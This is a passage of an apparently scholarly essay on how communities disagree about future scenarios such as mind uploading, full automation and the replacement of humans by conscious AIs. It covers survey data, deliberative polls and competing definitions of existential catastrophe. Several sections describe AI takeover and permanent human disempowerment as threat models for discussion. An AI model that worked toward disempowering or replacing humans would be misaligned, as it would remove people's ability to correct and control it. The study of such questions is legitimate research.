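Suppose two groups agree on every fact about the uploading future. The procedure works, nobody is forced into it, and uploads live as long as they like. One group rates this future +6 because people escape illness and death. The other rates it −6 because it thinks a human life needs a human body. Asking both groups to assume the same outcome would not change their ratings, since they already agree about what will happen.

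Many real disputes are about both facts and values. In the automation example, a third group might put the chance of flourishing at 40% and value it at only +6, because it thinks people need work. Its judgment would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−10) = −3.6, which is 7.6 points below the first group's. We can split that gap into a part due to facts and a part due to values. For the first, we multiply each difference in probability by the average of the two groups' values, and for the second, we multiply each difference in value by the average of their probabilities.

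- Expectations: 0.3 × 8 + (−0.3) × (−10) = 5.4
- Values: 4 × 0.55 = 2.2

Expectations therefore account for about 71% of the gap. The calculation assumes that +10 means the same to both groups, which is hard to check. It also treats expectations and values as independent, although people may doubt that machines have minds because the doubt is convenient for them. In that case, part of the 71% comes from values.

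We also can't infer how a group rates any single outcome from its overall judgment. The first group's +4 includes a 30% chance of something it considers terrible, so it could support automation and still call a loss of control a catastrophe.

Researchers have not collected both sets of numbers for the four test futures, so nobody can say what percentage of the disagreement is factual. Some gaps seem to be more about facts than values. American Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on AI within about three years, which suggests that their expectations changed more than their ideals. When Friis and Riley described a better and cheaper AI, the share of occupations that people would automate nearly doubled. Much of the opposition therefore depended on how well AI performed.

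Safeguards can have a similar effect. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if users had to approve an action first. They were therefore objecting at least partly to what might go wrong.

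The religious gap over gene editing looks more like a difference in values. Pew told respondents that the editing would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, and most highly religious Americans still rejected it. Some may have doubted the benefit or feared side effects, but these concerns would have to be much more common among religious people to explain the whole gap.

### Facts that nobody can check

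Some disagreements are not clearly about either facts or values. If engineers scanned a dying woman's brain and the resulting software greeted her husband by name, one friend might think she had survived and another that she had died. Both would expect the software to say the same things, so listening to it could not settle the matter. They might also share the same values, since both wanted her to live.

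Parfit offered a way to treat this as a question about values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, whether or not we call the result the same person. If he was right, the husband could know everything about the upload and still have to decide how much that continuation is worth to him. But someone who believes in a soul would say the husband was missing the most important fact.

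Whether an AI is conscious looks more like an ordinary question of fact, because it either has experiences or does not. But there is no agreed test, and an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings without having any. The public is also divided, with one in three people in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* believing that their AI might be conscious.

Uncertainty of this kind can look like a difference in values. Suppose a woman would value a world of conscious AI successors at +8 and a world of unconscious ones at −8. A survey question describes the AIs as conscious, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that they could be. Her answer will be 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−8) = −3.2. The researchers will count her as an opponent of conscious AI successors, although she would welcome them if she believed they were conscious.

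### From average ratings to shares of people

If a study reports how precise its average ratings are, readers can estimate how many people gave ratings above or below a given cutoff.

The 2023 uploading study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, for example, reports average approval of 4.58 out of 7 among the 298 people who believed in no afterlife (95% confidence interval 4.41 to 4.74) and 3.91 among the 340 believers (3.75 to 4.06). Half the width of such an interval is about 1.96 times the standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out the answers are) divided by the square root of the number of people, so the standard deviation is about 1.46 for both groups.

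Non-believers' average approval is 0.67 points higher than believers', a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations. If the answers in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the two curves overlap by about 82%, and a randomly chosen non-believer would approve more than a randomly chosen believer about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

| Belief about an afterlife | Above the midpoint (4) | Strongly approve (above 6) | Strongly condemn (below 2) |
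|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 65% | 17% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 56% | 11% | 7% |
| There is one | 47% | 8% | 10% |

So most non-believers probably lean towards approval, while believers are split almost evenly. Given the uncertainty in the believers' average, 43% to 52% of them could lean towards approval. Very few people in any group hold a view strong enough to resemble a verdict of catastrophe or success.

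These figures depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which cannot be exactly right because it puts about 5% of non-believers above the top of the scale. The true pattern could be quite different. If three-quarters of believers scored 4.75 and the rest scored 1.4, their average and standard deviation would be almost the same, but 75% would approve and 25% would be strongly opposed. The researchers promised to put their data online, and counting the answers directly would be better than any estimate.

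In Pew's 2021 survey, 26% of highly religious Americans and 64% of the least religious accepted gene editing. Converting these percentages under the same assumption puts the two groups about one standard deviation apart, roughly twice the gap between believers and non-believers over uploading. The Pew gap is larger partly because Pew compared the most and least religious people, while the uploading study divided everyone by a single belief.

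### How surveys can mislead

Small changes to a question can change the answers enormously. In a survey of college graduates, conducted as part of a Forecasting Research Institute forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to about one in 15 million. Neither number can be an opinion that people had settled on before the survey.

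An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in *Are the high risk estimates of AI extinction merely an anchoring bias*, thought the tournament's experts were probably less affected, because most had already considered the subject. If so, comparing experts with the public partly means comparing opinions people already held with ones they made up on the spot. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports a broader criticism from sociologists that pollsters create public opinion by demanding answers to questions the pollsters have framed.

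People's answers to many different questions may also reflect one general attitude. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report* on Clearer Thinking's survey of 403 Americans, respondents who worried more about job losses also tended to worry more about plagiarism and killer drones. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16 worries. Someone who seems to be judging a particular future may therefore be reporting how they feel about AI in general.

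More information does not have a predictable effect. Half of Clearer Thinking's participants read a one-sentence definition of each worry, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Travis M. suggests that values may drive concern as much as facts do, but also that participants may already have had stable opinions or been too worried to become much more worried.

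Longer reading did change minds in another experiment. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their view of how likely humans were to lose control did not clearly change. In the other groups, 718 people read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, for example as thinking or making decisions, and this made little difference. Content seems to matter more than this kind of wording, at least over a single session.

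Even a single organisation's figures can be hard to reconcile. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Its *Democracy and AI* gives a figure of 58% for "local elected representatives". Perhaps people have a lower opinion of local politicians, or the two figures come from different rounds of questions. Either way, it would be rash to quote either figure as the level of support for rule by AI.

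The choice of participants also matters. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's college graduates gave a median of 2%. The experiment by Hou and colleagues and the 2023 uploading study both recruited from Prolific, whose users are unrepresentative, and accepted only native or primary English speakers. The language requirement ensures that participants understand the text, but it leaves out most of the world's religious and national communities.

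Translation would add other difficulties. The usual German word for "mind" in philosophy, *Geist*, can also mean "spirit" or "ghost", so a German reading about a *Geist* entering a computer might think of something closer to a soul. A second translator can translate the German back into English to catch mistakes, but this won't reveal the different associations if they translate *Geist* as "mind".

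Finally, people may reject the facts stated in a story. The Helsinki researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been judging a suicide, even though the scientist survives in the story. Their earlier work somewhat eases this concern, because allowing for attitudes to suicide did not weaken the links with disgust and science fiction. They still recommend testing other kinds of uploading that rule out death.

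### What discussion does to opinions

If people form many of these opinions on the spot, researchers can give them time to form better ones. The political scientist James Fishkin developed one method, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that average opinions often change substantially, and that polarised groups can move closer together on complex policies. It does not extend that finding to symbolic issues tied to people's identity, so the finding may not apply to a debate about God's image or the survival of the species.

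In October 2023, Meta and Stanford held the largest such exercise on AI, bringing together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots over a weekend. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the shares of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
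| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

People became more positive in every country, but the gap between Brazil and the United States barely narrowed, from 27.8 to 27.3 points. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discussion that changes who agrees with whom from discussion that moves everyone in parallel, and these national averages moved mostly in parallel. If Americans had been more negative only because they knew less about chatbots, the gap should have shrunk.

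That does not prove the gap comes from values. Brazilians may have good reason to expect more from AI than Americans do, and each country deliberated separately in its own language, so neither group heard the other's arguments. Within each country, the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed ended up participating, so those who did were unusually willing to take part.

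Other experiments also suggest that people become more favourable to AI when they are informed about it. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports an experiment, with a control group, in which participants discussed using AI to help decide where refugees should live, how to get people off welfare and into work, and whether to grant parole. They were more supportive overall after learning about these uses. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, says it remains unclear how far such shifts differ between demographic groups. Average support could rise while these groups remain as divided as before.

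Discussion seems to reduce extreme disagreement within a group. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared people who used an AI guide to prepare for a discussion with people in two other conditions. The most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together in all three conditions, and did so most among people who had used the guide. People might converge because they have learned from each other or because they dislike standing out, so agreement at the end of a discussion is not always a considered judgment.

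Organisers increasingly use AI to run the discussions, which creates another problem when AI is the topic. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to take part if AI helped run the discussion, and that the size of this effect depended on their attitude to AI. The people most hostile to AI may therefore stay away. This could affect the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which in 2025 used an AI-enabled interface to question more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. The Dialogues reach many more countries than any deliberative poll on AI, but their headline results describe what people think and why, rather than how discussion changed their minds.

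None of these forums asked about the long-run futures on which communities might disagree most. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* project in October 2025 covered AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. In a Swiss citizens' assembly, whose results EPFL published, 40 people met for four days and made 20 proposals on governance. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Its members would discuss how fast AI should advance, and they could hardly do that without also discussing what future it was leading to.

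### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would first recruit people from perhaps ten communities, including AI researchers, committed transhumanists, several religions and at least two countries with different attitudes to AI. In poorer countries, interviewers would visit people at home, because an online sample would miss many of the most religious people. Bilingual members of each community would discuss the translations with ordinary readers to find out how they understood words such as "mind".

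Each participant would then go through the same steps:

1. Read short descriptions of the four futures, in random order. Half the participants get an open version that leaves the outcome uncertain. The other half get a fixed version, which stipulates for example that the people or AIs in it live well, that nobody was forced, and that the AIs are conscious.
2. Classify each future as a catastrophe, a success or neither, with the option of saying "don't know".
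3. Estimate how likely various outcomes are and rate how good or bad each would be.
4. Say how far they believed the facts they had read.

The main result would be how much the gap between two communities shrinks when the facts are fixed. Suppose 70% of one community and 30% of another call the open version of replacement a catastrophe, but only 35% and 25% say so of the fixed version. The gap falls from 40 points to 10, so different expectations explain 30 of the original 40 points. The gap could also grow. Two communities might both reject the open version, one because it expects unconscious machines and the other because it wants humans to survive. If the fixed version specifies that the AIs are conscious, the first community might change its mind, revealing a dispute about values that neither had noticed.

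The fourth step is needed to detect people like the woman who doubted that AIs could be conscious. Dropping the doubters would bias the results, because people who find conscious AI easy to imagine may also like the idea more. A better approach would be to randomly vary how strongly the text supports a stipulated fact, for example by adding expert testimony, and see whether verdicts change as belief does. For uploading, some versions could describe neurons being replaced gradually and others the brain being destroyed all at once. If verdicts depend on the method even among people who expect the same experiences afterwards, beliefs about personal identity are probably responsible.

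Some participants would then discuss the futures in groups that mix the communities, while others would only repeat the survey. Everyone would answer again six months later to show whether any changes last. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) helpfully asked 89 people at a Harvard event how probable an AI catastrophe was and, separately, how much priority the world should give it. But their audience had chosen to attend an event about a book that Soares co-wrote, so the larger study would need to assign people to discussions at random.

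The study would also need to be large. If opinion in each community is fairly evenly split, it would need about 800 people per community for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap between two communities. With ten communities and two versions, that comes to 16,000 participants, provided everyone judges all four futures. Ipsos ran a larger survey in spring 2026, which asked people whether products that use AI made them nervous.

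## What the disagreement means for defining existential catastrophe

Anyone who ran such a study would have to tell participants what counts as a catastrophe. Specialists have the same problem with "existential catastrophe", and they can choose from at least five definitions:

- *objective value*: an event that destroys most of the value the future could really have had, whatever anyone thinks;
- *expected value*: an event that removes a large fraction of the value someone could expect from the future;
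- *extinction or collapse*: an event that ends humanity or civilization, whether or not that is bad;
- *consensus*: an event that every reasonable outlook counts as a disaster;
- *self-determination*: an event after which humanity can never again choose its own course.

### Value that people can be wrong about

Bostrom writes of "desirable" development and Ord of humanity's "potential". On the objective reading, both terms refer to what would really be good, which people can get wrong. The best reason for defining catastrophe this way is that people can be content with something terrible. If a government drugged every child from birth so that nobody minded spending life in a cell, the inhabitants would say that all was well, and a definition based on their opinions would not count this as a catastrophe. Under the objective definition, an outsider could still say that humanity had lost nearly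 everything without knowing it.

Ord leaves open what humanity's potential consists of. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time working out what to do with the future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They allow that almost no one would want to live through a nuclear winter, so people can guard against that without settling the question. But slower technological progress looks like a threat to a transhumanist and like a precaution to many others, and humanity can't wait until after the Long Reflection to decide whether to slow down.

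In 2013 Bostrom classified existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches and keeps "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that people who lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major new technology would fail this test, as would people who died in a nuclear war. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", whereas Kass feared a world of enhanced humans.

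### Value that someone expects

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) identifies a gap in Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event people should strive to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the destruction was not permanent, although Bostrom's definition requires it to be.

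They solved this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The takeover counts as soon as it happens, because it makes good futures much less likely and so lowers expected value, which is the sum of the values of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If humanity later loses its last hope of escape, it also loses most of the remaining expected value, so this is a second existential catastrophe.

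The opposite of an existential catastrophe is an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event that leaves the future with much more expected value than before. (J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.) Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably one, and an escape from the regime would be another.

Greaves compares judging an event by its actual outcome with judging it by its expected outcome. If we go by actual outcomes, nobody living under the regime can be sure that its takeover was an existential catastrophe until they know how history ends. Even helping a stranger across the road could count as one, because it slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and that could lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange but harmless to call this kindness an existential catastrophe,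 since you had no way of knowing what would follow. If we go by expected outcomes, only the takeover counts.

Expectations bring a difficulty of their own. Suppose that powerful AI has secretly made the regime permanent, and one day the public finds out. Everyone's hopes collapse that day, but the harm happened at the takeover. Greaves avoids calling the discovery a catastrophe by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence of. Learning that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe on this definition if

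*V₀ − V₁ > α (V₀ − Vₓ)*

Here *V₀* is the expected value of the future before the event, *V₁* is its expected value if the event happens, and *Vₓ* is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The fraction *α* sets how large a loss has to be to count. Greaves deliberately leaves *α* vague but mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable choices.

Applying the formula also requires choosing whose values to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", which works as long as "we" care about the same things.

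### One event, two verdicts

Suppose that either humans will lead the future or conscious AIs will replace them. Group A values a human-led future at 40 and replacement at 100. Group B values a human-led future at 100 and replacement at 0, the same as immediate extinction. Both groups put the chance of replacement at 20% until some event, perhaps the release of an AI that seeks autonomy, raises it to 90%.

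| | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 | 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94 |
| Group B | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 |

The same event is an existential eucatastrophe for Group A, which gains 42 points (an 81% increase), and an existential catastrophe for Group B, which loses 70 of its 80 points (87.5%). The groups agree on every probability, so better forecasts would not reduce their disagreement.

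B's verdict still depends on *α*. If *α* is 50%, any loss of more than 40 points is an existential catastrophe, so this loss of 70 points qualifies. If *α* is 90%, the loss has to exceed 72 points, so it does not qualify.

Now suppose that, against the odds, humans stay in charge. The event did Group B no harm if we judge it by the outcome. If we judge it by expected value, B suffered an existential catastrophe and then had a eucatastrophe when its expected value rose from 10 to 100. Group A had a eucatastrophe first and then lost 54 of its 94 points of expected value, which is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50%.

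Group A need not see every obstacle to AI successors as a catastrophe. If governments had permanently banned replacement before the event, A's expected value would have fallen only from 52 to 40, a loss of 23%. But a total utilitarian who imagines trillions of happy AIs might value replacement at 10,000 rather than 100. Expected value before the ban would then be 2,032, and the ban would remove 98% of it. Someone could therefore reach the conclusion Shulman and Bostrom describe, that failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe.

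Any threshold for existential catastrophe also leaves out the losses that fall below it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilization 5% less valuable forever. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. People whose only aim was to prevent existential catastrophes would choose the government despite the lower expected value. Bostrom thought the concept of existential catastrophe was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. Forethought doubts that most futures fall into these two groups, partly because groups with different values might each end up controlling a share of space.

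### Extinction or collapse only

Cremer and Kemp want to keep disputes about value out of the scientific study of extinction. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (roughly, the view that people should sometimes choose whatever is expected to be best for the far future). They think few people accept this combination. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Men made up 90% of the 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished their paper in a book, they wrote that defining existential risk by loss of value always ties the field to one group's values.

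They propose that some researchers study what could kill everyone or cause a global catastrophe, while others debate how bad extinction would be and which societies would be good. Their argument supports limiting the term "existential catastrophe" to extinction and collapse, though they don't propose a new definition. Researchers with opposite ideals could then agree on which events count and check each other's work. Greaves adds that people in some scientific settings discourage talk of value, so a purely descriptive definition might make the subject easier to discuss there.

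*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a report on a forecasting project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

These numbers are precise, but using them to define a disaster is still a judgement. Half a billion contented farmers who each produced $1,000 worth of goods a year would have an economy of $500 billion, so by this definition they would be living in an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar problem when they ask why a long future without industry should appal people who value virtue, freedom or equality.

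Even defining extinction as a catastrophe requires a benchmark for how long humanity should have lasted. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so Greaves restricts the term to *premature* extinction. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* treats a future in which humanity never leaves Earth as premature extinction, because people could have lasted far longer by spreading into space. Someone who expected humanity to stay on Earth would not call that extinction premature.

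### What every reasonable outlook rejects

Cremer and Kemp suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to list the dystopias worth avoiding under most value theories than to agree on humanity's potential. The consensus definition is a strict version of that idea.

The best defence of it is political. Preventing an existential catastrophe might require surveillance, bans or enormous spending, and a government that imposes these should be able to give people reasons they can accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies can support the same basic institutions, each for their own reasons. Similarly, a Catholic, a Confucian and a total utilitarian would all reject a regime that tortured most of its subjects forever, even though they would give different explanations of why it was wrong.

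But if all reasonable outlooks must reject an outcome, very few outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Greaves mentions several views on which human extinction might not be enormously bad. Some philosophers see no value in creating happy people. Others give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be good overall. If these views are reasonable, the death of every human is not an existential catastrophe under this definition. Its supporters could reject such views as unreasonable, but then they need a test of reasonableness that does not simply favour their own outlook. They could instead require only that most outlooks reject an outcome, but then they need a way to count outlooks.

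### Keeping the ability to choose

People who disagree about the best future may still agree that humanity should be able to change its mind. If A or B is mistaken, humans can correct the mistake a century from now, provided they are still in charge. Under the self-determination definition, losing that ability is an existential catastrophe, and no one has to say what the right choice would be to apply it.

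*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as an outcome separate from extinction and collapse. It describes disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the means to restore it. This could happen without an initial disaster if people handed over one decision after another to AI, with good results each time, until they had no way to take any of them back.

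Permanence is more plausible with advanced AI than it has been under any human government. Human rulers die, and their successors can want something else. Forethought explains that an AI enforcing a constitution could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to make sure its goals had not drifted.

The definition is hard to apply when people give up control on purpose. In Shiller's future, humans choose to have fewer children until humanity dies out. One could say that they exercised their ability to choose to the end, or that they took it away from everyone who might have followed. Supporters of the definition also have to say who "humanity" is, because a permanent world dictator is human and would still have plenty of choices.

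### The five definitions and the four futures

The table shows whether each definition counts the arrival of each test future as an existential catastrophe, on the assumption that the future is permanent and its inhabitants live well.

| Definition | Enhancement | Uploading | Full automation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective value | Probably not | Depends on how much is lost if uploading is death | Depends on how much better the best future is | Depends on how much human survival is really worth |
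| Expected value | Depends on whose values and expectations | Depends on whose values and expectations | Depends on whose values and expectations | Yes for group B; a eucatastrophe for group A |
| Extinction or collapse | No, unless a new species counts as extinction | Depends on whether uploads count as humans | No | Yes |
| Consensus | No | No | No | No |
| Self-determination | No, if people control their own implants | No, if uploads control the computers they run on | Yes, if people can never take back control from the machines | Yes, unless AI successors count as humanity |

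All five definitions give some answers that few people would accept. For example, under the objective-value definition, the full automation future could count as an existential catastrophe simply because the best possible future would be far better, though most people would call it a missed opportunity.

The expected-value definition can be applied with anyone's values, even vile ones, so a dictator who cares only about ruling could correctly call his own overthrow an existential catastrophe. The definition also doesn't require the loss to be lasting. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and gives them lives of torture, with the world returning to normal by 2200. With enough victims, expected value falls as far as it would in an extinction. She suggests that people who want to exclude such cases could also require the loss to be permanent.

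If extinction and collapse are the only existential catastrophes, then extinction after Shiller's comfortable last generation counts as one, just as extinction by massacre does, but a permanent world dictatorship does not. Forethought describes a superintelligent AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves some humans as we conserve giant pandas. If the AI kept a few million humans alive and ran a thriving economy, this would not be an existential catastrophe by the forecasters' definition.

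The consensus definition produces its strangest result for replacement, because the test future doesn't specify how the humans disappeared. If the AIs murdered all eight billion of them, almost every outlook would condemn the killing. But a total utilitarian could still think the AIs' happiness more than made up for it, and that one dissenting view would prevent the murders from counting as an existential catastrophe.

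The self-determination definition classifies a happy world under a benevolent AI that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction, though many people would much rather live under the AI than die. Yet it would not apply if humans stayed in charge and chose for centuries to keep billions of digital minds in misery, because the humans could stop at any time and so would not have lost the ability to choose.

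### Risk to humans and risk to intelligent life

Much of the disagreement about replacement is about what "humanity" means. Ord and Bostrom both use the word to include successors to our species. Greaves's best extinction-based definition requires those successors to be sentient as well as intelligent. Whether an event counts as extinction depends on whether the definition refers to humans, intelligent sentient life, or intelligent life of any kind.

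| What happens | Do humans end? | Does intelligent, sentient life end? | Does intelligent life end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and no intelligent life returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs that feel nothing replace humans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious AIs replace humans | Yes | No | No |

Convergence Analysis considers a case in which humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. Bostrom's wording covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, so human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe in this case. Convergence Analysis prefers to refer to humanity and its "descendants", which excludes the new species. Under that wording, though, an existential catastrophe might not be very bad if the new species or an alien civilization made good use of what humans left behind.

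The distinction also affects what people should work on. Forethought discusses someone whose only aim is the survival of civilization that began with humans. This person would have no reason to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), because AIs that killed everyone would still continue that civilization. Ord, who also cares about what such a future would be like, lists alignment as the highest priority.

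### Forecasts and surveys that leave the term undefined

A probability of "existential catastrophe" means little unless readers know which events it covers. Ord's best-known estimate is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, a figure that includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction. Economists have made the same mistake in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which gives one in six as Ord's probability of human extinction by 2100, right after a 5% estimate of extinction or near-extinction from the forecasting website Metaculus. A reader would conclude that Ord thinks extinction is about three times as likely as the forecasters do, but part of the gap may come from outcomes in which people survive.

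"P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will bring disaster, has the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" for different scenarios, usually extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard way to calculate the number. Two researchers who both say 20% may be worried about different things. If one counts any future under AI rule as doom and the other counts only extinction, they could disagree about how likely extinction is.

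Surveys of the public have mostly been about extinction, even when their titles refer to existential risk. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK which three factors were most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, so respondents who most feared a permanent dictatorship had no reason to mention it. In *Psychology of existential risk* (2018), Schubert said he would discuss only extinction and not other kinds of existential catastrophe. His finding that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad unless prompted therefore doesn't show what they think of a world where humans survive under the permanent rule of AI.

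The forecasting project run by Rosenberg and colleagues shows how much estimates of AI risk can depend on the question. After eight weeks of discussion, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among 11 people worried about AI and 0.12% among 11 sceptics. The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a 50% fall in population and very low wellbeing, and the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The longer period probably explains much of why these medians were closer, because the worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. But anyone who saw only the first pair of medians would think the sceptics expected AI to go well.

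Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The researchers note that not all participants would see this displacement as bad, so treating the dates as forecasts of catastrophe adds a value judgment that the forecasters may not share.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the terminology, repeats the advice. Researchers could also ask for separate probabilities of extinction, collapse and disempowerment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does in its analysis. They could then ask how bad each outcome would be.

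### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They would therefore reject the conclusion, which someone might draw from the example of A and B, that an event can only be a catastrophe for one group or another. They reply that disagreement does not show there is no right answer, just as the Earth moved even when people disagreed about whether it did. If human survival is worth as much as group B thinks, then group A is mistaken, and the event is a catastrophe however many people celebrate it. Cremer and Kemp accept part of this reply, since they write that the popularity of a moral view does not show whether it is right.

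Critics answer that A and B cannot settle their dispute by observation, as the astronomers could settle theirs. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral codes more plausibly differ because people grow up in different ways of life than because some people perceive moral facts better than others. Realists can respond that self-interest and poor reasoning also distort moral judgments, and that some old disputes, such as the one over slavery, have largely ended. Nobody knows how much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts.

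Even if the realists are right, a government can't prevent the objectively worst future until it knows which one that is, and A and B will each claim to be right. People also can't assume that the truth will eventually be accepted and acted on. Forethought notes that future rulers could learn what is good and not care about it, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change their minds.

If realism is true, both groups have a reason for caution, because either could be wrong and an irreversible choice would remove the chance to find out. A realist could therefore believe that objective value is what ultimately matters and still use the self-determination definition to decide what to prevent. But if group A is right, waiting delays the creation of the happy AIs, and people who wait too long may lose the chance to create them.

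## What the disagreement means for the values given to AI

Engineers can't wait for groups A and B to settle their dispute, because any AI that acts on its own needs a goal. If they build an extremely powerful system that does exactly what they intended and give it group A's values, it will work towards a world of conscious AIs without humans, which group B considers no better than extinction. With group B's values, it may permanently prevent AIs from replacing humans, and a total utilitarian in group A could lose almost everything they hoped for. Reliability makes the outcome worse for the group whose values weren't chosen, because a faulty system might have failed to reach its goal.

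Groups that agree today could also come to disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series, compares people who think wellbeing is pleasure with people who think it is getting what one wants. Both groups want good hospitals, since illness reduces pleasure and keeps people from getting what they want. But if AI could redesign minds, the first group might aim for constant bliss with few desires left, and the second group would see little good in that.

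One response is to find the correct moral theory and build it into the AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel objects in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who found this theory could not prove it to everyone else, and would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He thinks designers should instead look for a fair way to choose principles.

### What people would want if they knew more

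In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that an AI should act on what people would want if they understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but leave him disappointed. The AI would model every living person's mind in detail and predict what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

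Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the outcome depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI would leave the options open.

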